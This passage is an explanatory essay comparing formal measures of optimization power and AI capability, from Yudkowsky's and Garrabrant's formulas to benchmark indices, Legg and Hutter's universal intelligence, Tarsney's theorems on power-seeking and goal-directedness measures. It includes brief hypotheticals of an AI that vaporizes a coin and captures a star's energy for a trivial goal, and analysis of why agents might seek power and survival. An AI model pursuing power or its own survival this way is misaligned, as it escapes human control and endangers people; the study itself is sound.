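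Commenters on Altair's post objected to both the growth requirement and the unit. One argued that utility can grow exponentially only because optimization power itself can grow, so constant power should produce slower growth, and the rate of change of utility would be a sufficient measure. The same commenter suggested using the standard deviation of expected utility across all the agent's options as the unit, so that shifting or rescaling utility would not affect the result. In *What is optimization power, formally?*, a reader of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* looking for a definition found Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive, partly because measuring a change in utility doesn't show how a process gets its power.

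Even a measure that comes out in bits can have this problem. The researcher John Wentworth showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to making outcomes as short as possible to describe, in a code that gives the best outcomes the shortest descriptions. If we use this to measure utility in bits, the number of bits one action saves over another equals its extra expected utility, so multiplying every utility by 7 also multiplies the bits by 7.

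### Garrabrant's measure

One way to avoid being led back to expected utility is to drop one of the six requirements. Garrabrant proposed a measure that does without convex-linearity. It defines an action's *disturbance* as how much the action changes the world, whether or not the change is good. The action's optimization is then the least disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well as the action did.

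MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by KL divergence. For an action that raises expected utility, the score is

the smallest value of: sum over all outcomes x of Q(x) × log₂ (Q(x) ÷ R(x))

where Q is the baseline and R ranges over all distributions with an expected utility at least as high as the action's. For A, the closest such distribution has probabilities of 1/6 for the worst outcome, 1/3 for the middle and 1/2 for the best. Its expected utility is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, the same as A's. The worst outcome contributes 1/3 × log₂ 2, or 0.33, the middle contributes nothing, and the best contributes 1/3 × log₂(2/3), or −0.19. The total is 0.14 bits. A changes the probabilities much more than this, by making the middle outcome certain, but the extra disturbance wasn't needed to do as well and earns nothing.

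When an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative. The size of the score is the smallest disturbance to the resulting distribution that would restore the baseline expected utility. B gives even chances of the worst and best outcomes. Changing those chances to 5/12 and 7/12 restores an expected utility of 2.33, a disturbance of 1/2 × log₂(6/5) + 1/2 × log₂(6/7), or 0.02 bits. So A scores +0.14 and B scores −0.02, in line with expected utility.

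MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel state that this measure meets all the requirements except convex-linearity. They prove strict monotonicity for actions that improve on the baseline and describe the case of harmful actions as similar, but strict monotonicity fails for harmful actions. An action that gives the worst outcome 32% of the time and the middle outcome 68% of the time has an expected utility of 2.04, slightly better than B's 2, but it scores −0.037 against B's −0.020. This happens because the repair starts from the probabilities the action produced. B already gives the best outcome half the time, and moving probability from worst to best raises expected utility by 4 for each unit moved. For the other action, the smallest repair moves probability from worst to middle, which raises expected utility by only 3 for each unit.

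A variant in a footnote avoids this. It starts from the baseline in both directions and measures how much disturbance it would take to do as badly as the action did. This gives B a score of −0.026 and the other action −0.020, which is the right order.

Giving up convex-linearity means that there is no longer a score for each outcome. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without information. An observer who sees the middle outcome happen can't work out how much optimization it represents without knowing what else the action might have produced. Nor can we find the score of a mixed strategy by averaging, as the room-tidying robot shows. With the same baseline of 1/2048 as before, the bits depend on how reliable the robot is:

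| How often the robot succeeds | Yudkowsky's measure, averaged | Garrabrant's measure | Garrabrant's measure with the KL divergence reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 3.3 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 11 | infinite | 11 |

Yudkowsky's measure gives the 50% robot half the score of the perfect one. Garrabrant's gives the perfect robot an infinite score and the 50% robot about 1 bit.

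The last two columns differ because KL divergence isn't symmetric. The formula above puts the baseline first, whereas the usual formula for how far an optimizer has moved things from the baseline puts the new distribution first. With the baseline first, the score depends almost entirely on how rarely the robot fails. A 90% robot would still score 3.2 bits in a house where the room had a 1 in 100 chance of being tidy anyway. With the new distribution first, moving to that house lowers its score from 9.4 bits to 5.5. The order hardly matters in the three-outcome example, where reversing it changes A's score from 0.14 to 0.12. But for very reliable systems, it determines whether the score reflects how rare success was under the baseline or how rarely the system fails. Garrabrant's verbal idea fits both versions, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that other measures of disturbance are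 possible too.

### Weighting the bits by utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel brought in utilities differently. They kept Yudkowsky's formula but replaced the baseline probability of outcomes at least as good as the actual one with the share of baseline expected utility that comes from those outcomes, and nicknamed the result "Yudtility". They wanted reaching the second-best of three outcomes to count for more if that outcome is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

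Shares only make sense if utility has a zero point, so this measure sets the worst outcome's utility to zero. In the example, the middle outcome contributes 1/3 × 3 = 1 and the best contributes 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, for a total of 7/3. The best outcome therefore accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores log₂(7/4), or 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together account for the whole total, so reaching the middle outcome scores 0 bits. A scores 0 bits and B averages 0.40, so the measure again ranks them in the wrong order.

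| | Expected utility | Yudkowsky, averaged | Weighted by utility | Garrabrant | Altair (2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Action A | 3 | 0.58 | 0 | +0.14 | +0.29 |
| Action B | 2 | 0.79 | 0.40 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

The weighted measure is also brittle, because its weights depend on the worst outcome. Suppose we add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000, which has no chance of happening with or without the optimizer. The other three utilities, measured from the new worst outcome, are now 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004. These are so close that the weights make almost no difference, and A and B go back to 0.58 and 0.79, the scores that Yudkowsky's formula gave.

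MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that a bad enough imaginary outcome can push the score as low as one likes. But under their own formula, the score rises toward Yudkowsky's as the imaginary outcome gets worse, and loses the information about utilities that the formula was supposed to add. Either way, the measure fails the "not weird" test, since an event that can't happen shouldn't change how much optimization took place.

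### Orderings or utilities

Altair later changed his mind. In *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023), he argues that a measure of optimization doesn't need utilities. He counts a system as optimizing when its state moves up some ordering over time. One of his examples is a planet covered with craters, where probes that land roll downhill and collect at the bottoms, far from where they came down. The ordering is "lower is better", but nobody has to prefer lower places for the probes to end up there.

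Altair thinks a utility function belongs to an agent, which has to choose between actions with uncertain results. A crater makes no such choices, and neither does natural selection. Agents are one kind of optimizer, and Altair wanted to understand optimizers in general first.

His measure takes Yudkowsky's bits for the state where the system ends up and subtracts the bits for the state where it began. Staying put then scores zero, and moving down the ordering scores less than zero. *The Optimization Toolbox* (2023), a companion draft, also subtracts the average that the system would have reached by default, since some systems drift up or down without any help. In the three-outcome example, this means subtracting 0.72 from each score in Yudkowsky's column. Doing nothing now scores zero, but B (+0.07) still scores higher than A (−0.14).

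*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a reply to Altair, explains why no such adjustment will help. Suppose one agent reaches either the best or the third-best state, and another reaches either the second-best or the fourth-best, each with fixed probabilities. If those probabilities differ between the agents, a ranking of states may not settle which agent did better. Averaging Altair's bits would settle it, but that treats the bits as values, and the agents are then maximizing expected value.

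For actions A and B, averaging Yudkowsky's bits is the same as calculating expected utility with utilities of 0, 0.58 and 1.58 for the worst, middle and best outcomes. These values make the step from middle to best larger than the step from worst to middle, whereas in the stated utilities it is only a third as large. So both measures average over chance, but they assign different values to the outcomes.

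The number of bits separating one outcome from the next depends on the baseline probabilities. If the worst outcome had a baseline probability of 80% and the others 10% each, A would rank above B, with 2.32 bits to B's 1.66. But someone choosing between a safe result and a gamble has no reason to change their mind on learning what would have happened if they had not acted, and expected utility ranks A above B whatever the baseline.

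Altair's position is easier to defend when chance plays no part. If each system follows one definite path, an ordering and a baseline are enough to score where it ends up. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a web page that defends the same approach, acknowledges that an ordering alone shows only whether a path goes up. Comparing how strongly two paths optimize requires something more, such as a probability measure or a utility function. Since people can rarely predict with certainty what a real system will do, the objection applies to most of the cases people worry about.

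### Conventions and real disagreements

Some of these differences are harmless as long as writers state their choices. Bits and nats measure the same thing, as do scores with and without the do-nothing average subtracted. Altair wants to reserve "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with physics, where power is energy per unit of time. Yudkowsky used the term for the total. The difference is only in wording, but it could mislead a reader who compares the two numbers. For a single goal, the unit in the expected-utility formula is also a convention, but comparisons between different goals depend on it.

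The disagreement over whether to average utilities or bits reflects a question about whether optimization is a matter of how good a result is or how hard it is to reach. A commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post imagines someone who wants to maximize their income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so strict monotonicity requires it to have the higher score, even though the robbery is presumably harder to pull off. The reply is that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. Someone who neither enjoys robbing people nor makes much money from it isn't an impressive optimizer of income, even if the crime is difficult.

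The same disagreement came up years earlier, with AI in mind. *How to measure optimisation power* objected that bits show how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. A system whose answer takes ten thousand more bits to find than the human answer, but is only a tiny bit better, "is not one to fear". A commenter replied that the gain is small because the problem leaves little room for improvement, and that the measure is right to count the extra difficulty. Both points can be true, but they matter to different arguments. Judging whether a system could find an obscure flaw requires knowing how small a target it can hit, while the danger of giving it an easy opportunity to cause harm depends on how much is at stake.

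The choice of baseline also changes the result. Altair asked in 2012 what the world would be like without an optimizer. The matter that makes it up might be gone, or it might be there but doing nothing. A commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise, so that the baseline for an AI system connected to a network would be every possible signal it could send, all equally likely. Altair objected that random output from a powerful machine can be very destructive. A car with no driver stays still, but a car with random steering swerves and hits things. The commenter replied that a car with zero intelligence at the controls is the one that hits things. If the goal is to avoid accidents, a car that never leaves its parking space scores zero against Altair's baseline and does very well against the commenter's.

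## Is optimization one quantity or several?

Suppose everyone agreed to use Yudkowsky's formula with the same baseline. The number would still reveal very little about how an optimizer got its result. A padlock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and one of them opens it. If every setting is equally likely when nobody is trying, anyone who opens the lock exerts −log₂(1/10,000), or about 13.3 bits of optimization. But people who open it can differ in several ways, and we might have any of these in mind when we call someone a stronger optimizer:

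- *Rarity of the result.* One setting in 10,000 opens the lock, however a person finds it. This is what the bits count.
- *Resources spent.* Someone who tries a setting every second needs about 83 minutes on average. Someone who knows the code needs a few seconds.
- *Difficulty of the search.* A badly made lock may click whenever a dial reaches the right digit. A person can then solve each dial separately and needs at most 40 settings.
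- *Breadth.* A locksmith can open thousands of other locks. Someone who only knows the code can open this one.
- *Reliability.* One thief opens the lock every time, and another succeeds half the time.

Averaging the bits partly accounts for reliability, as it did for the room-tidying robot. But it gives the same score to a system that always achieves 10 bits and one that achieves 20 bits half the time and none otherwise.

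Yudkowsky treated rarity as the basic quantity and built other ideas, such as intelligence, from it. Commenters on his 2008 posts doubted that rarity was an adequate basis for those ideas.

### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that a target's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to find. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it. A bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its structure leads the searcher the wrong way. The clicking padlock and the silent one both have one solution in 10,000, but only the clicking one is easy to open.

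Another commenter suggested that there must be a transformation that expresses the hard space in terms of the easy one, so that we could compare the two targets fairly. Legg replied that such a transformation is easy to define but doesn't help. We could list the options from best to worst and pick the first, but we would have to solve the problem to write that list.

We could instead include difficulty in the baseline by measuring how often a simple searcher would open the lock in 40 tries. A searcher that turns one dial at a time and listens always opens the clicking lock, so opening it scores zero bits. On the silent lock, the same searcher has a 40 in 10,000 chance, so opening it scores about 8 bits. The scores now reflect difficulty, but only for that kind of searcher.

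Yudkowsky himself raised this problem in reply to a commenter. The commenter had said that a program that finds the highest peak in a mountain range seemed more powerful than one that climbs a single hill, even if the two summits were equally rare. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't trying to describe a space relative to one way of searching it. The options that lie close together for a human engineer are not the ones that lie close together for natural selection, and a problem that is easy for one mind can be hard for another.

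A commenter called Toby compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so the only solutions are all ones and all zeros. In the second, the bits must make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. The first task scores 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. The second has many more solutions, so it scores lower, even though composing a song is much harder than writing the few lines of code that solve the first. If the song had a million times as many solutions, as Toby's description suggests, its score would be only about 20 bits lower.

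Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people's minds invent a short program for it without apparent effort. A mind too dumb to see the pattern might have to work hard on every bit but find it easy to sing MP3s. The first task would be the harder of the two for a program that could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed. He concluded that the human idea of "impressiveness" is best built from the more primitive idea of optimization.

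This is a good defence of the bits as a measure of how rare a result is. But judging how impressive the result is takes much more information, such as which programs a particular mind would think of first and how long it can run them. Two people can agree on the bits and disagree about all of that. Arguments about AI often depend on this extra information. For example, whether a system will find a security flaw depends on whether its way of searching leads there, and the flaw's rarity among all possible inputs is a poor guide to this.

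### Power and effort

"Optimizing harder" can mean achieving more or trying more. Several readers complained that an exhaustive search gets the highest possible score under the formula. In a later discussion, a defender of the formula replied that this is true only if the search has enough time. An AI that someone will smash in a year unless it produces something would score zero if it spent the year searching blindly. The critic answered that a ten-minute search and a ten-year search would then get different scores, so the measure isn't well defined. The defender proposed scoring a whole system, including its hardware and the power available to it, so an algorithm by itself would have no score.

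Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguishes power from effort. In this reader's view, power is the effect a mind has on the world, which other minds can observe without caring how it searches. Effort, or "optimization pressure", is closer to what computer scientists study when they count the steps an algorithm takes, so it depends heavily on the search method.

A system's score in bits of optimization can rise without the system becoming more powerful, and a system with a low score can still have enormous effects. One commenter imagined a machine that solves a small puzzle with eight possible states. It scores 3 bits for each scrambled puzzle it solves, so after two puzzles it has scored 6 bits but is no stronger than before. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. It can exert at most about 1 bit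 of optimization, but it could still vaporize the coin and then surround a star with solar collectors to power an endless investigation into whether the coin was really gone. Anyone living near that star would care about that effort, which the score doesn't measure.

Developers now sell effort as a setting. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, which control how much it works on a problem before answering. The company Artificial Analysis runs AI models through a collection of tests and combines the results into an "Intelligence Index". Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives these figures for the same model, where a token is a short piece of text:

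| Effort level | Index score | Tokens written (millions) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

Going from the low setting to the maximum takes about five times as many tokens and six times as long, and adds 14 points. Index points aren't bits, but if we treat them as a rough measure of power and divide by tokens, in the spirit of Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, the model is four times as intelligent at the low setting as at the maximum. That may be a reasonable description of its efficiency, but the bottom row is more relevant to someone worried about what Astra could do.

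### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

Power and effort can both be high in a system that does only one thing. One commenter on Yudkowsky's posts imagined a "Village Idiot" who learns the password of an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now do things that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky's requirement of breadth excludes this case, because the password is useless for other tasks. To apply that requirement, though, we have to decide which other tasks count, and how much.

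The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used as their measure of capability, is one answer. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale built from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. The difficulty is that few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

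expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

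Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the available scores. When some models have been tested on two benchmarks, their scores link the two, so Epoch can compare models that have no benchmark in common. It then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

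Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that a single number for capability is over-simplified. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to check how much a single number misses. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

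The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and of similar size, from 0.19 to 0.30 for the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

Burnham first described the second component as being good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions on a computer, but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague immediately said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

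Burnham estimated missing scores from the five nearest neighbours in the dataset, which may make the models look more alike than they are. Earlier factor analyses of language models had also disagreed, with one finding a single general factor and another finding three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends Epoch's method to estimate four abilities for each model, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models.

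Even a perfect general factor could arise in two situations, which Burnham calls the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

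In the deep world, a risk argument can treat a high score on the index as good evidence that a model will do well at a dangerous task that nobody has tested. In the contingent world, a high score mostly shows that developers have invested in many areas, and we would have to ask whether they invested in that task too. Burnham takes the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models can't have trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor, though it's hard to know what counts as unusual when developers don't disclose their training data.

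### Rankings that reverse

If capability were one quantity, a model with more of it should rank higher on every good test, apart from noise. GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch index in September 2026. But OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that it scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra led by 97.6% to 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

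Astra wins 77.4 to 76.4 if we average these two tests, but Fable wins 72.6 to 70.7 if Humanity's Last Exam counts twice. One model beats another under every choice of weights only if it scores at least as high on every test, and neither model does here.

The ranking of two models can reverse within a single field too. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test in OpenAI's table, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which OpenAI also lists under coding, Gemini scored 19.1% and Sol scored 37.3%.

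A change in how an index is built can have the same effect. Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index at release, about five points behind Fable 5.1. Within a week, Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the index, and the two models tied at 53. Less than three months after its release, Astra scored 57 on the version in use in November.

The leading models of the next generation also did best on different tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the overall index, physics reasoning and factual knowledge, while Astra leads on scientific work in a computer terminal, building interactive 3D scenes and a robotics test. OpenAI also claims a lead of 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*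 (2026) reports that Fable's score there covers only 113 of the 122 tasks.

A newer version of a model can get worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the Intelligence Index but lost three on the company's coding index, mostly because it left key facts out of its answers on one of the tests.

All of these comparisons are between models that are close in overall capability. A general factor that explains half of the variation will rank a model from 2023 below one from 2026 on nearly any test, because the overall gap between them is much larger than the differences in their particular strengths and weaknesses. That is enough to support the argument that a much more capable system will probably also be better at a given dangerous task, but not to decide which of two leading models is more dangerous.

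### Why a common factor doesn't give ratios

Even if the reversals went away and one factor explained nearly all the variation in scores, dividing one model's score by another's would not be meaningful. The evidence for a common factor is only that scores rise and fall together, which leaves its zero and unit as arbitrary as those of a utility function.

Epoch's index gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, so GPT-5 is 15% higher. If Epoch had scaled the index so that they scored 50 and 30, GPT-5 would be 67% higher, and the index would predict the same benchmark scores. In an early version of the index, GPT-5 scored 2.7. Gregory Lewis gives that example in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026).

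Lewis also makes the stronger claim that the gaps between scores are suspect. The Celsius scale has an arbitrary zero, but a rise of ten degrees means the same change in temperature anywhere on it. Whether a gain of ten points on the Epoch index always means the same amount of progress depends on the formula that turns capability into an expected score. The S-shaped curve in that formula is a convention, and other curves can fit benchmark data just as well while spacing the models differently. Epoch also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without this assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

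Lewis acknowledges that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, since models' scores and their ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. He worries more about the choice of tests. Around 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length, researchers also introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Epoch's index rose faster from mid-2024, and Lewis suggests that part of the acceleration could come from giving reasoning models more reasoning tests, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive.

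Some measures have a true zero. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. By Lewis's figures, the horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

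Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so equal steps in ability show up as repeated doublings of time. On a log scale, the horizons follow the Epoch index fairly closely. Someone could reply that time is what matters and our intuitions about ability are wrong. The models would rank in much the same order either way, so their order can't settle which scale is right.

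The ratio between two models also depends on the success rate required. On METR's measure, Opus 4.6 scores about 2.5 times as high as Opus 4.5 when models must succeed 50% of the time, but only about 1.4 times as high when they must succeed 80% of the time.

Games are the best case for a ratio scale. In the mathematical model behind chess ratings, each player has a strength, and the odds that one beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, and a strength of zero means always losing. This works because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at chess. In other areas, test results are a much less direct measure of ability. A model that beats another on coding problems at odds of 1,000 to 1 isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at writing software. Even in chess the ratio can mislead, since the best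 programs practically never lose to a human, but few people would say they are infinitely better at the game.

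## Can it be measured without naming the goal?

Chess ratings work partly because every player has the same goal. Most systems that people want to compare have different goals, and the number of bits a system can score depends heavily on its goal.

An AI that vaporizes a coin to stop it from landing heads can score at most about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of landing tails anyway. If its goal were for a hundred coins all to land tails, the same AI could score 100 bits. The maximum score is −log₂ of the baseline probability of the outcome the system ranks highest, so the goal and the baseline set the limit before the system acts.

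A commenter on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post imagined two identical agents that pursue whatever goal they are given, one with an easy task and the other with an impossible one. The commenter asked whether they should score the same, because they are the same machine, or whether the agent that reaches its goal should score higher. The reply was that the easy task would probably produce the higher score, which could make comparisons between goals unfair. The commenter thought a measure based on utilities should compare only agents with the same utility function.

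Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power in bits doesn't solve the puzzle either. If the easy task is tidying a room that would otherwise almost certainly stay messy, one agent scores 11 bits and the other scores zero. If the task would have been completed anyway, both score about zero.

The broad risk argument compares a chatbot with a machine that designs nanotechnology, so it needs a measure of optimization power that depends on the machine and not on its task. KL divergence can be calculated without naming a goal, but it scores wrecking a tidy room as highly as tidying a messy one. Researchers have also tried averaging over many goals, measuring what an agent could do whatever its goal, and inferring the goal from what the agent does.

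### Averaging over many goals

Shane Legg, who objected that small targets can be easy to hit, had already proposed a measure of his own with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they score an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate, where each environment hands out its own rewards:

universal intelligence = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

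Here V(μ), which is at most 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

The identical agents now get the same score, because each is tested in every environment and not only on the task it happened to receive. But the coin-vaporizing AI will score low even if it can capture a star's energy, because it ignores all rewards and cares only about its coin. The measure suits agents that accept any goal, whereas many worries about AI concern systems that have acquired a goal of their own.

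The weights are also open to dispute. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in command for chess would make chess-like environments shorter to describe and so give them more weight. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this justification. The measure is also hard to use in practice. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that it is only "asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close it has come.

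### What an agent could do

The philosopher Christian Tarsney had a different reason to define power without naming the agent's goal. Many researchers expect AI agents to seek power by default, because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney tests this claim mathematically. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over final outcomes.

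"Wider" can mean several things. On the simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. A stricter definition requires the range to extend further in every direction, as it might for an agent that gets more money or computing power to use as it likes. Tarsney also considers looser definitions in which the outcomes can be relabeled before the ranges are compared. Under these definitions, an agent that can guarantee either tea or coffee has more power than one that can guarantee only water.

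Next he imagines an agent with random goals. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. If it has to choose between two positions and one gives more power, the results are:

| Definition of more power | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| Same lotteries and more | Picks more power over half the time |
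| Wider in every direction | Practically always picks more power |
| Same lotteries and more, after relabelling | Picks more power at least half the time |
| Wider in every direction, after relabelling | Picks more power over half the time |

Several familiar forms of power fit these definitions. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that follows from doing nothing. A surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival can only add options. Free information can't remove options either, because the agent can ignore it.

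Power in this sense solves both puzzles. Identical agents in identical positions have equal power whatever their tasks, and an AI that can build solar collectors around a star has enormous power even if it cares only about a coin. But Tarsney proves that no definition of this kind can rank every pair of positions and still predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose.

An example with four possible outcomes shows why. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 0 for one outcome and 1 for the other three, prefers A because it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 in B. A fussy agent, with a utility of 1 for one outcome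 and 0 for the rest, prefers B because its expected utility is 1/2 there and 1/3 in A. So we can't say which position is more attractive to agents in general unless we know whether they tend to be fussy.

A numerical score doesn't help. Tarsney considers a score that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to each set, and averages the results. In this example, A and B both average about 0.65, so they have equal power by this measure, yet an agent of either type has a definite preference.

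He thinks the first two definitions will rarely rank real choices, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. The exception is when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better than that, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. So how much this supports worries about AI depends on whether future systems will have such a chance. The theorems predict much less in a world where many agents hold each other back.

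Power also isn't the same thing as optimization. Tarsney imagines a group of friends so deferential that, when they order a pizza, anyone who asked for a different topping would get it. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, but none of them uses it because they all like mushrooms and green peppers.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

We could try to infer the goal instead of leaving it out. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it is pursuing a given utility function than by guessing at random.

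The assumption has to allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. For every average level of utility that an agent could reach, the measure takes the most random behaviour that reaches it, so that it assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. It then picks whichever of these predicts the real behaviour best. When the agent makes a single decision, this amounts to

goal-directedness = highest value, over all k, of the average of [log₂ P_k(decision) − log₂ (1 ÷ number of options)]

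where P_k is the probability that a Boltzmann optimizer with strength k would make that decision, starting from equal probabilities. The number k can also be negative, for an agent that avoids what the utility function ranks highest.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese on its left or its right. The mouse smells where the cheese is and moves left or right. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction uses k = 0.69, which also gives the mouse an 80% chance of going toward the cheese. The score is about 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats in the paper's units. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

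In the railway example, multiplying the agent's ratings by 10 changed the value of k at which the danger began. Here it doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting k shrinks by the same factor. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and they mention that anyone who disagrees could make such a mouse's score negative.

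The measure can give very different results from Yudkowsky's formula. Suppose the coin AI must open a padlock with 10,000 settings to reach the coin, and it picks the right setting every time. It scores only 1 bit on Yudkowsky's formula, but its goal-directedness is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, because a lucky guess was so unlikely. This seems closer to what people mean when they call the coin AI a strong optimizer. But a broken machine stuck on the right setting would also score 13.3 bits. To tell the two apart, we would have to change the lock's combination and see which still opens it.

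All of this assumes that we know which utility function to test. If we don't, we can choose a class of utility functions, calculate the score for each, and keep the highest. Shifting or rescaling a utility function doesn't change its score, so for the mouse we only need to test one that favours cheese, one that favours no cheese, and one that is indifferent.

However, someone still has to decide what the utility functions can be about. If they can be about the system's own actions, any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because we can always say its goal was to do exactly what it did. This is the same problem as inventing a ranking for thirty coin flips after seeing them. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by considering only the effects of the actions. They say that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be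 very informative.

They tested both versions in a small simulated world with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward it. The agent gets 10 points for being on the goal square, loses 10 for being on a cliff square, and loses 1 anywhere else. As they made the agent act at random more often, both versions' scores fell toward zero. They then used an agent that always played optimally and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the official goal fell, because doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. Its score stayed high when the goal was treated as unknown, because it always headed for the nearest goal squares, and so its behaviour fitted a narrower and harder goal than the one it had been given.

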